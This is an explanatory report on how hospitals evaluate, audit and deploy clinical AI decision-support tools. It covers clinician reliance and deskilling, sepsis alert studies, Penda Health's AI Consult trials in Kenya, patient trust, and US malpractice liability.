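The AI's task may also be only part of what the doctor is trying to do. A wrong diagnosis counts as harmful in an evaluation if the doctor accepts it, but on a ward it might prompt a blood test that reveals the real problem. Clinicians may find unplanned uses, such as showing an AI's explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to a colleague.

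These are good reasons to measure more than reliance, but wrong advice is still just as dangerous. A tool that helps doctors talk to patients can also lead them to miss a bleed, and a hospital needs to know about both effects. *Over-Relying on Reliance* itself suggests more realistic tests, such as asking radiologists to write a diagnosis in their own words instead of accepting or rejecting the AI's. It does not recommend abandoning measures of reliance.

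A hospital can address most of the objections by scoring the doctor's final plan and recording partial acceptance separately. It can also let doctors order further tests during the exercise. The two ratios work best for tools that give checkable answers, such as whether a scan shows bleeding. They are poorly suited to tools that summarise records or suggest questions to ask.

### Auditing a tool in routine use

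Once the tool is in use, the hospital no longer knows the right answer to every case. A biopsy result may take a week, and a missed cancer may take two years to appear. Often the hospital never learns the answer, because doctors mostly order further tests for patients they already suspect are ill. If the AI and the doctor both miss a small bleed and the patient recovers, nobody finds out. An audit that uses only confirmed diagnoses will therefore tend to miss the errors that the AI and the doctor share.

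Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, describe a related problem they call AI omission trust, in which clinicians treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. If a clinician then misses the diagnosis, an investigator will probably record a human mistake, because the log contains no alert. They offer this as a hypothesis and have no data on how often it happens, but it is still a good reason to audit cases where the AI raised no alert.

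A hospital can audit decisions with blind second reads, in which another clinician judges a sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the first clinician's decision. A second reader who saw the output might make the same mistake as the first, and the audit would then count a wrong decision as right.

It makes sense to sample disagreements more heavily, but the hospital then has to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose clinicians' decisions differed from the AI's output in 100 of 1,000 cases. The hospital rereads all 100 and a random 90 of the other 900. It finds the clinician was wrong in 30 of the disagreements and in 2 of the sampled agreements.

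Each sampled agreement represents 10 cases, so the 2 errors found among them suggest about 20 among all 900 agreements. Adding the 30 errors found in disagreements gives an estimated total of 50, or 5% of all cases. Dividing the 32 errors found by the 190 cases reviewed would give a misleading 17%, because the audit sampled disagreements more heavily. An audit of disagreements alone would miss the estimated 20 errors shared by the clinician and the AI, though that estimate is very rough because it is based on only two cases.

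Second readers make mistakes too. If both readers are right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no question and err independently, they will disagree in about 9.5% of cases, and the second reader will be wrong in half of those. A third reader or a later test should settle each disagreement before anyone counts it as an error.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare misses. A 10% sample of the 884 unflagged head scans in the earlier example would have a 19% chance of including at least one of the two missed bleeds. The hospital would do better to also search its records for patients who came back within a month and turned out to have a bleed.

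Second reads measure the accuracy of the final decision. To calculate the two reliance ratios, the hospital also needs to know what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. It could find this out by hiding the advice on a small random share of non-urgent cases until the clinician has recorded a first answer.

**Inserted test cases.** A hospital can add past cases with known answers to the normal queue and show wrong advice on some of them. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Clinicians should know that test cases exist but not which ones they are. The software must reveal each test as soon as the clinician decides, and keep it out of real patients' records and away from anyone who might act on it. The tests should be few because each one slightly delays a real patient.

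Planting errors is the most direct check on whether clinicians still catch errors, but small samples again limit its precision. If a clinician catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 58% to 92%. That is too wide to rank individual doctors, so hospitals should mostly pool the results across a department.

**Logs by subgroup.** For each case, the log should record:

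- the software version and its alert threshold
- what the AI recommended and when its output appeared
- whether the clinician opened the output
- the clinician's decision, and the reason for any override

Yu and colleagues also recommend recording the AI's explanation and stated confidence. This advice is sensible, although their study does not show that their scoring formula works in practice.

An average can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose an audit finds 100 cases of wrong advice, and clinicians caught 76 of them. They caught 68 of the 80 cases involving adults (85%), but only 8 of the 20 involving children (40%). The hospital should break results down by age, sex, ethnicity, language, site, scanner and time of day. Some of these groups will be small, so it may have to combine several months of data before drawing a conclusion.

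The clearest sign that review has become a formality is a fall in the share of planted errors that clinicians catch. Other signs are approvals made in less time than it takes to read the case, identical reasons on every override, and a rate of agreement with the AI that stays the same when the AI gets worse.

Near-total agreement may also be a warning, but it may just mean the tool is very good. Radiologists who used the pulmonary embolism detector, for instance, rejected far fewer flags in the second year than in the first. Deliberately inserting a few errors would have helped to show why.

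*Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (2026), a position statement from a British society for heart ultrasound, describes "operator's dropout", in which people who aren't required to stay involved may rely on the AI too much and make more errors than people who intervene regularly. A hospital that finds signs of this should look at workload before blaming the clinicians, because someone with 30 seconds per case can't do a proper review, however well they understand the tool.

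### Losing skill

Hospitals also need to know how clinicians perform without the AI, because software fails and networks go down. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes three risks to clinicians' skills. Deskilling is losing an ability. Never-skilling is failing to develop one because the AI did the work a trainee would have learned from. Mis-skilling is learning something wrong from the AI's mistakes.

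The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off at random according to the date. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

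| Period | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, on days without the AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, on days with the AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without the AI fell by 6 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who were used to the AI became less motivated and less focused without it.

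But other things besides the AI changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose by 74%, from 795 to 1,382. The researchers did not know how long doctors spent looking for growths, so they could not check whether the doctors were rushing. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as we would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

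Detection was also lower on days with the AI than before the AI was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. If doctors had only become worse at working without the AI, detection on the AI days should have stayed at least as high as before. A change in patients or workload would better explain a drop on both kinds of day, as would a loss of skill too large for the AI to offset. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, and these matter most for preventing cancer.

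Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, likewise cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

Two other studies did not find a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

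| | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval ruled out a relative fall as large as the one in the Polish study, though the two studies measured different things. The evidence for the less experienced group is weaker, because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

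*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that covered more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found many adenomas at the start improved, while the others stayed about the same. The study was done at one centre, and some of its authors had developed the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to the AI, which could have masked a loss of skill. The editorial also suggests that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, but all 19 doctors in that study were experienced.

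These results may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. That would be reassuring for a hospital that permanently stops using a tool, but less so for one whose software fails for a morning, because its doctors would be in much the same position as the Polish ones.

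The October review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats skill loss as only a signal because it found just one study, the Polish one. It recommends measuring performance with and without AI. The Norwegian and Japanese results make a large, lasting loss of colonoscopy skill less likely, but they don't show what happens to other skills, such as diagnosing patients from their history.

A hospital can test this by scheduling regular work without the AI where that is safe, or by giving clinicians past cases to read unaided. It would need about 820 colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. One doctor would take years to do that many, so this check also has to cover a whole department. Trainees have no earlier skill to measure against, so the hospital can compare them with a fixed standard or with trainees who learned without AI.

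### When to retrain, redesign, narrow or withdraw

The right response depends on who makes the mistakes and where.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A few clinicians accept errors that colleagues with the same display and workload catch | Retrain them, then test them on new cases |
| Most clinicians make the same mistake | Redesign the display or the workflow |
| Results are poor for one patient group, site or shift | Narrow the tool's use until the hospital has fixed the problem |
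| Clinicians ignore right advice as well as wrong | Show them the tool's local record and make the advice easier to check; withdraw the tool if it still adds nothing |
| Detection without the AI falls | Schedule more unaided work and retrain |
| Decisions are worse with the tool than without it | Suspend it, and withdraw it if a redesign does not help |

Retraining is the cheapest response and often the first that managers suggest, but wrong advice still misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial after 20 hours of training. If most of a department accepts the same wrong advice, a better display or more time is likely to help more than another course. A hospital that narrows a tool's use should switch it off for the excluded patients, because a policy of ignoring its output for children, for example, will fail on a busy night.

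When the hospital judges whether decisions are worse, it should weigh errors by the harm they do, since finding ten more minor fractures may not make up for missing one brain bleed. It should also compare those decisions with its real alternative. If review makes an accurate tool's answers worse, as the accuracy condition allows, the problem may be the review rather than the tool.

The hospital should set its limits before launch, because it will be reluctant to stop using a tool it has paid for. For example, if its clinicians caught 80% of planted errors in the pre-launch test, it could decide to suspend the tool if they catch 24 or fewer of the next 40. If they still catch 80% on average, and the cases are independent, the hospital would suspend the tool by chance only about 0.3% of the time. If their true rate had fallen to 50%, it would suspend the tool about 92% of the time. A fall to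 70% would usually go undetected, so a hospital that could not accept that would need more test cases or a stricter limit.

Some events, such as a software fault that attaches results to the wrong patient, are serious enough to justify stopping a tool without waiting for statistical evidence. A major update should trigger a new pre-launch test, because clinicians may have learned to watch for errors the tool no longer makes and be unprepared for new ones.

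## Getting a tool's advice through to patients

Clinicians can rely on a tool appropriately and still do little for their patients, because accepting good advice is only one of the steps needed. The tool first has to flag the right patient, and a clinician has to see the flag in time to act on it. After the clinician accepts the advice, the patient's care has to change, and the new care has to work.

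### From flag to benefit

Suppose 500 patients have a treatable condition, and treatment helps one in ten of those who would not otherwise have received it.

| Step | Share who get through | Patients left | What could raise the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the patient | 80% | 400 | A better model, complete records, a threshold set for the hospital |
| Clinician sees the flag in time | 70% | 280 | Faster results, fewer alerts, someone assigned to watch for them |
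| Clinician accepts it | 60% | 168 | Fewer false flags, a display that is easy to check |
| Care changes | 50% | 84 | Earlier flags, enough staff and drugs to act on them |
| Patient benefits | 10% | About 8 | Better or earlier treatment |

This tool catches 80% of cases but helps fewer than 2% of the patients who have the condition. A perfect tool would help only about two more patients if everything else stayed the same. If clinicians instead saw, accepted and acted on every correct flag from the existing tool, 40 patients would benefit.

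The three middle steps depend heavily, but not only, on clinicians. A doctor can't respond to a flag that arrives after the patient has gone home, or order a scan if the scanner is broken. Clinicians also affect the first step, because a tool that reads their notes can miss a symptom nobody wrote down.

Some of these losses do no harm. Care may stay the same because the doctor had already started the right treatment. Pushing clinicians to accept every flag would also be a mistake, because many may be false.

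In a trial of 22,641 adults in US primary care, an AI read patients' heart tracings for signs of a weakly pumping heart, and clinicians in one group saw the result. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.5% of the flagged patients in that group received a new diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of flagged patients whose clinicians worked as usual. Showing clinicians the flag therefore led to about five extra diagnoses per 100 flagged patients.

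In another randomised trial, alerts about dangerous heart tracings seem to have affected patients' care and outcomes. According to *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, high-risk patients received more intensive care when doctors got the alerts, and 0.2% of them died of heart disease, against 2.4% without alerts. The confidence interval for the reduction in risk ran from 44% to 99%, so the true benefit could be much smaller than these figures suggest.

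### What happened with sepsis alerts

Hospitals have more experience with sepsis alerts than with most other AI tools. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health records company Epic Systems, when University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an area under the curve of 0.63, which means the model had a 63% chance of scoring a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, compared with 50% for guessing.

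At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It flagged 18% of all hospital stays, and about 12% of those flags were correct. Most of the correct flags were of little use because the patients had received antibiotics in time anyway. Only 183 flags, about one in 38, were for patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

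Epic had reported much better performance. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites areas under the curve from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

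The model may also have been picking up doctors' suspicions, since its inputs included antibiotic orders. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an opinion piece from October 2026, cites a drop in accuracy from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. A model like this can look accurate while mostly flagging patients whom doctors are already treating.

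Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flags that were right, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

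Version 2 is clearly better, but at least three quarters of its flags were still false or nearly so at every site. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or flood its staff with alerts. When version 2 was right, it typically flagged patients 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis. That leaves time to act, but the study did not test whether the alerts led to earlier treatment.

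The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, had more encouraging results. It prompts a clinician to evaluate each alert and confirm or dismiss it. A 2022 study by Adams and colleagues, which Taj and colleagues reviewed, analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. Patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die than the others. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial, but Adams and colleagues did not randomly assign patients to quick or slow confirmation.

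Patients whose cases doctors confirmed quickly may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their survival. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients have straightforward infections and a 10% risk of death, and the other 400 have complicated illnesses and a 20% risk. Doctors quickly confirm 80% of the straightforward cases but only 40% of the complicated ones. Even if speed makes no difference to survival, 12.5% of the quickly confirmed patients will die, compared with 16.7% of the others. Adams and colleagues adjusted for severity, but could adjust only for what the records contained. Taj and colleagues rate the study at serious risk of bias.

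Developers built TREWS with sustained input from nurses and intensive care doctors, and the opinion piece describes this as a major reason for the tool's better results. That is plausible, but TREWS and Epic's model also differed in their training data and in how hospitals supported them.

### Giving the alert to someone else

In Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch programme, which began in the emergency department in 2018, nurses from the rapid response team watched a model's risk scores on a dashboard and looked up the records of high-risk patients. A nurse who was concerned called the doctor responsible, who decided what to do. The nurses could filter out false alarms, and a phone call is harder to ignore than a pop-up. But the arrangement takes nurses' time, and a nurse can dismiss a correct alert.

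Better evidence for this approach comes from Advance Alert Monitor, which predicts when patients on ordinary wards will deteriorate. Remote nurses reviewed its hourly scores for 19 US hospitals. Taj and colleagues report that patients who triggered an alert were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals that had not yet started the programme. The study was not randomised, and it tested the model and the nurses together, so we can't tell how much the nurses contributed.

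Other studies have tested different ways of getting sepsis advice to staff. In the table, the Thai trial comes from Taj and colleagues, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, and the alert to nurses from *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*. The Saudi results come from NEJM Journal Watch and HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026) describe the feedback trial in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, and Clinical Trials Arena reported its results.

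| What staff received | Design | Care | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert in a US emergency department, plus a message to a pharmacist | Randomised, 598 patients | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 | 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 |
| Alert in a Thai emergency department | Randomised by cluster | 68% had antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% | No reported reduction in deaths |
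| Alert to emergency nurses | Before and after | 5 points more compliance with a standard set of treatments | 1.9 points fewer hospital deaths from sepsis |
| Rule-based alert to nurses and doctors on Saudi wards | Randomised by ward, about 60,000 patients | More blood lactate tests and fluids | Fewer deaths in hospital within 90 days |
| AI feedback to doctors on their sepsis care | Randomised by cluster, 301 patients | 82.9% compliance, against 70.1% | No significant effect on intensive care admissions or 30-day deaths |

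All five improved care, but the evidence on survival is mixed. The feedback trial was far too small to detect a realistic difference in deaths. The Saudi trial was large enough, and its alert used no machine learning, firing when a patient met two of three simple criteria. The hospitals trained staff to use the alert and expected them to acknowledge it. Whether staff respond to an alert can evidently matter more than how sophisticated it is.

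### AI Consult in Kenya

The best evidence on a language model in everyday care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and treat patients on their own. Penda worked with OpenAI to study AI Consult, a tool that checks the officers' notes during visits. One officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would have missed "on any other day". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

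Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Whenever the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o reviews the notes so far and returns one of three colours:

- green, a tick that means no concerns
- yellow, a bell the officer can open or ignore
- red, a pop-up the officer must acknowledge before continuing

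The officer can acknowledge a red warning and leave the decision unchanged. An earlier version of the tool gave advice only on request, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Penda also tried checking the notes only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about reversing it.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The tool also checked the other clinicians' notes but hid its warnings, so the researchers could count how many warnings those clinicians would have received. Independent physicians then rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used AI.

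| | First month | After active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval) | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |
| Visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, with AI Consult | 35% to 40% at the start | 20% |
| The same, with warnings hidden | 35% to 40% at the start | 40% |

At first, clinicians who saw the warnings resolved barely more problems than those who did not. Penda then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic as champions, discussed cases where a warning had helped, coached individuals and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved fell by about half. Clinicians also began to trigger fewer red warnings, which suggests they were learning from the warnings.

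Persuasion was probably only part of the reason, because Penda had also rewritten the tool's instructions and made it faster after finding that warnings often arrived too late. The delay may have mattered a great deal in some cases. During the first month, an infant with fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. Red warnings did not appear reliably then, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

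The study's figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These are large gains, but the raters judged only the written record. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some may have documented their care better without changing it much. Pairs of raters also agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it. Patients reported no significant difference in how they felt eight days later.

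A randomised trial has since tested whether patients benefit. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

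The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% in the other group. Adjusting was right, but the trial still gives only weak evidence of a benefit.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Treatment failed in only 2% of cases, so a tool that prevented one failure in five would have prevented about 19 in a group of this size. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

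Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits from the trial rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with AI, a finding that NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) put in its headline. But the trial found no clear improvement in prescribing antibiotics for fever or in diagnosing high blood pressure, which were more direct measures of what clinicians did, though some of those comparisons involved few patients.

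Clinicians also did not fully follow most of the advice. Reviewers rated 92% of 1,000 red warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed only 19.5% in full, 57.3% in part and 23.2% not at all. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its result is a better guide to ordinary use than to what the tool could achieve with strong support.

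### How clinicians decide whether a tool gets used

Clinicians influence whether a tool is adopted long before they respond to one of its warnings. They may sit on the committee that chooses the tool, run the pilot, recommend the tool to colleagues or refuse to use it. Published studies can make almost any tool look promising to such a committee. Strong and colleagues classed the findings of 121 of 140 studies as positive, but few measured what happened to patients, including only 4 of the 26 on treatment decisions.

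A hospital can first run the tool with its output hidden, as Penda did, to see how many alerts it would produce and how many would be right. It can then show the alerts to a small group and watch how people work with them. Penda's tests before launch missed its tool's delays, which Penda discovered only by observing clinicians at work.

Champions are useful because clinicians can ask a colleague who knows both the tool and the job, but a champion can also end up promoting the tool too hard. Penda ranked clinicians by how many visits they ended with a red warning unresolved, and for clinicians near the best end of the ranking, the rate of such visits fell from 20% to zero. In the later trial, reviewers considered about 4% of red warnings at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A clinician who resolves every warning may therefore be accepting some bad advice, or rewording the notes until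 the warning disappears. Rankings should give clinicians credit for rejecting a warning when they have good reason to.

Refusal has protected patients and staff from poor tools. The hospital that withdrew its detector for blocked brain arteries did so because most of its flags were false. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. That was partly reasonable given so many false alarms, but alert fatigue may also have led staff to miss correct alerts.

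Hospitals can be slower than their clinicians to give up on a tool. According to Epic figures that Wong and colleagues cite, more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version of the sepsis model in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second. The second version was more accurate at all four sites and every threshold the researchers tested.

Clinicians' resistance can also keep a good tool's advice from reaching patients. Penda's managers reviewed the red warnings that clinicians were ignoring and found that most were sound. Some clinicians did not see the warnings in time because they wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy. The apparent distrust was therefore partly a timing problem, which coaching could fix. Elsewhere, doctors might avoid a tool because it adds work or because they fear lawsuits.

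A hospital can find out whether staff are ignoring useful alerts or unhelpful ones through blind second reads of a random sample of ignored alerts. If most were correct and useful, the hospital should find out why staff ignored them. If most were wrong or added nothing the doctor didn't already know, it should fix or withdraw the tool. Managers who begin with more training risk teaching staff to trust a tool that is unreliable or unhelpful.

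Clinicians can also adopt AI without waiting for the hospital. In an AMA survey, 66% of US doctors said they used some form of AI at work in 2024, up from 38% in 2023, but only about 12% used it to help with diagnosis. Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners in 2024 and found that 20% used generative AI in clinical practice, most often ChatGPT. Use has probably grown since, because the models have improved considerably.

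A doctor can consult a public chatbot without telling anyone, so these figures may include a good deal of unofficial use. The doctor may get a helpful second opinion, especially where no specialist is available. But the hospital has no record of the advice, can't audit it, and may not know that patient details have left its systems. Banning public chatbots could simply make doctors more secretive about using them. Doctors would have less reason to use them if the hospital provided an approved chatbot that was at least as good.

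### Patients' trust in clinicians who use AI

Patients may judge a clinician differently when they know AI is involved. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 members of the public to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. Each watched a video of a technician who either used a reference book, asked an AI to check the scan, or had an AI check it automatically. In half the videos, the technician made two mistakes and corrected them.

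Viewers rated the technician's expertise at 5.7 out of 7 with automatic checks, 5.0 when the technician asked the AI for help, and 4.6 when the technician used the book. They may have seen automatic checks as part of a well-run clinic and looking something up as a sign of doubt. The difference between asking the AI and using the book could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that patients think less of someone who asks an AI for help.

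Mistakes lowered viewers' opinion of the technician even though every scan ended successfully, while their trust in the AI hardly changed. Kim and colleagues made the AI right every time, so the study didn't test how patients react when a clinician follows wrong advice. The technician's task was to obtain a clear image, and patients may feel differently about a doctor who uses AI to choose their treatment. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged professionals less favourably for relying on computerised decision support.

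In the Kenyan trial, patients were equally satisfied whether or not their clinician had AI Consult. But the tool never appeared on a screen they could see, so the result is weak evidence of how they would feel if they knew the clinician was using it. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether the advice helped. In the earlier Penda study, patients who raters thought had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). A clinician who follows good advice not to prescribe an antibiotic may leave the patient less satisfied.

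## Who is liable when advice was followed or overridden

When a patient is harmed after a clinician follows or rejects an AI's advice, a court may have to decide who pays. US courts have decided very few cases about clinical AI, so lawyers mostly reason from ordinary malpractice law. Researchers have asked mock jurors to judge invented cases, and the results suggest that a correct AI warning makes a doctor's mistake much harder to defend.

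### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence in the US has to prove four things, each of them more likely than not:

- the doctor owed the patient a duty of care
- the doctor breached that duty
- the breach caused an injury
- the injury did damage that money can compensate

Once a doctor has treated someone, the duty of care is rarely in dispute. Whether the doctor breached that duty depends on the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done with the resources available. Expert witnesses explain that standard to the court. Most states apply a national standard, though some give more weight to local practice. A wrong diagnosis is not a breach if a competent colleague could easily have made the same mistake.

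A claim can fail even when the doctor clearly erred, because the plaintiff must also prove that the error caused the harm. Suppose a radiologist carelessly dismisses a correct AI flag for a brain bleed and the patient dies. If prompt surgery saves 40% of such patients, this one would probably have died anyway, so the family loses under the traditional rule, though some states allow a claim for the lost chance of survival. With AI, the family may also need to show that the doctor saw the flag in time, and the hospital may have no log of when it appeared.

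### Eight possible cases

The best-known analysis of how these rules apply to AI is by three legal scholars, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. An AI can recommend standard or unusual care, its advice can be right or wrong for the patient, and the doctor can follow or reject it. That makes eight cases. In four of them the patient gets the right treatment, so there is no injury to sue over. These are the other four:

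| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Care the patient received | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and right | Rejected | Unusual | Yes |
| Standard but wrong | Followed | Standard | No |
| Unusual but right | Rejected | Standard | No |
| Unusual and wrong | Followed | Unusual | Yes |

The last two columns are identical, so the AI's recommendation does not affect liability. Suppose an AI recommends twice the usual dose of a cancer drug. A doctor who gives the double dose and harms the patient has departed from the standard of care, and the AI's advice is no defence. A doctor who gives the usual dose is probably not liable, even if the patient dies because only the higher dose would have worked.

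Price and colleagues, quoted in Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, therefore concluded that the "safest" legal use of AI was to confirm what the doctor already planned to do. They also saw that this gives doctors worried about lawsuits a reason to ignore an AI whenever it disagrees with them, even though an AI that performs better than doctors must sometimes disagree. If an AI's unusual recommendations were right 90% of the time, a doctor who rejected all of them would be well protected in court but would give the wrong treatment to 90 of every 100 of those patients. Some of the under-reliance on AI that researchers attribute to distrust may instead be doctors protecting themselves from lawsuits.

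### If using AI becomes the standard

The standard of care changes as doctors' practice changes. If competent doctors routinely follow a tool's unusual recommendations, a doctor who follows a wrong one gains a defence, but a doctor who rejects a correct one may no longer be able to defend that choice as standard practice.

Price and colleagues expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence "well before" they held doctors liable for rejecting it, according to a passage quoted by the trade news site HealthExec. One reason is that many courts protect a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority of the profession. Early users of an AI could form such a minority. Once most doctors use it, the same rule could protect, for some time, those who still work without it.

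AI will probably become part of the standard of care tool by tool. FDA authorisation and guidelines from specialist societies would help to establish a tool as standard, but what competent doctors do matters most. The radiologist Saurabh Jha told the medical news site MDedge that if AI became standard for detecting pulmonary embolism, a doctor who missed one without using it could be at legal risk. Jha thought medicine had not reached that stage. Most of the 18 US and European surgeons in focus groups run by Gerke's team also thought AI was not yet standard, though many expected it to become so, Medical Economics (2025) reports.

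Even then, the standard of care would hardly require doctors to do whatever the AI recommends. No competent doctor would give thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with mild nausea because a tool suggested it. A court would more likely ask whether the doctor used the tool on a suitable patient and checked its advice as a careful colleague would have. It is unclear how much checking would be enough when nobody can inspect the model's reasoning. The legal scholars Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau have also warned that doctors who defer to AI for legal reasons could lose the skill to notice when the AI's performance deteriorates.

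The eight cases fit treatment advice better than image reading, because a bleed detector doesn't recommend standard or unusual care. When a radiologist misses a bleed, the dispute is over whether a competent radiologist would have seen it, and a correct flag from the detector can look like proof that the bleed was visible.

### What mock jurors decide

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 members of the public to judge radiologists in two invented lawsuits, in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. One radiologist had missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient. The other had missed a lung cancer, and the patient died after the delay in treatment. The researchers randomly varied whether the case involved an AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

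| Share who sided against the radiologist | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI had flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI had missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Difference | 22.9 points | 15.2 points |

In the bleed case, just over 56% of participants who were told nothing about AI sided against the radiologist, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. That share was about 17 points higher when the AI had correctly flagged the bleed, but only about 6 points lower when the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist.

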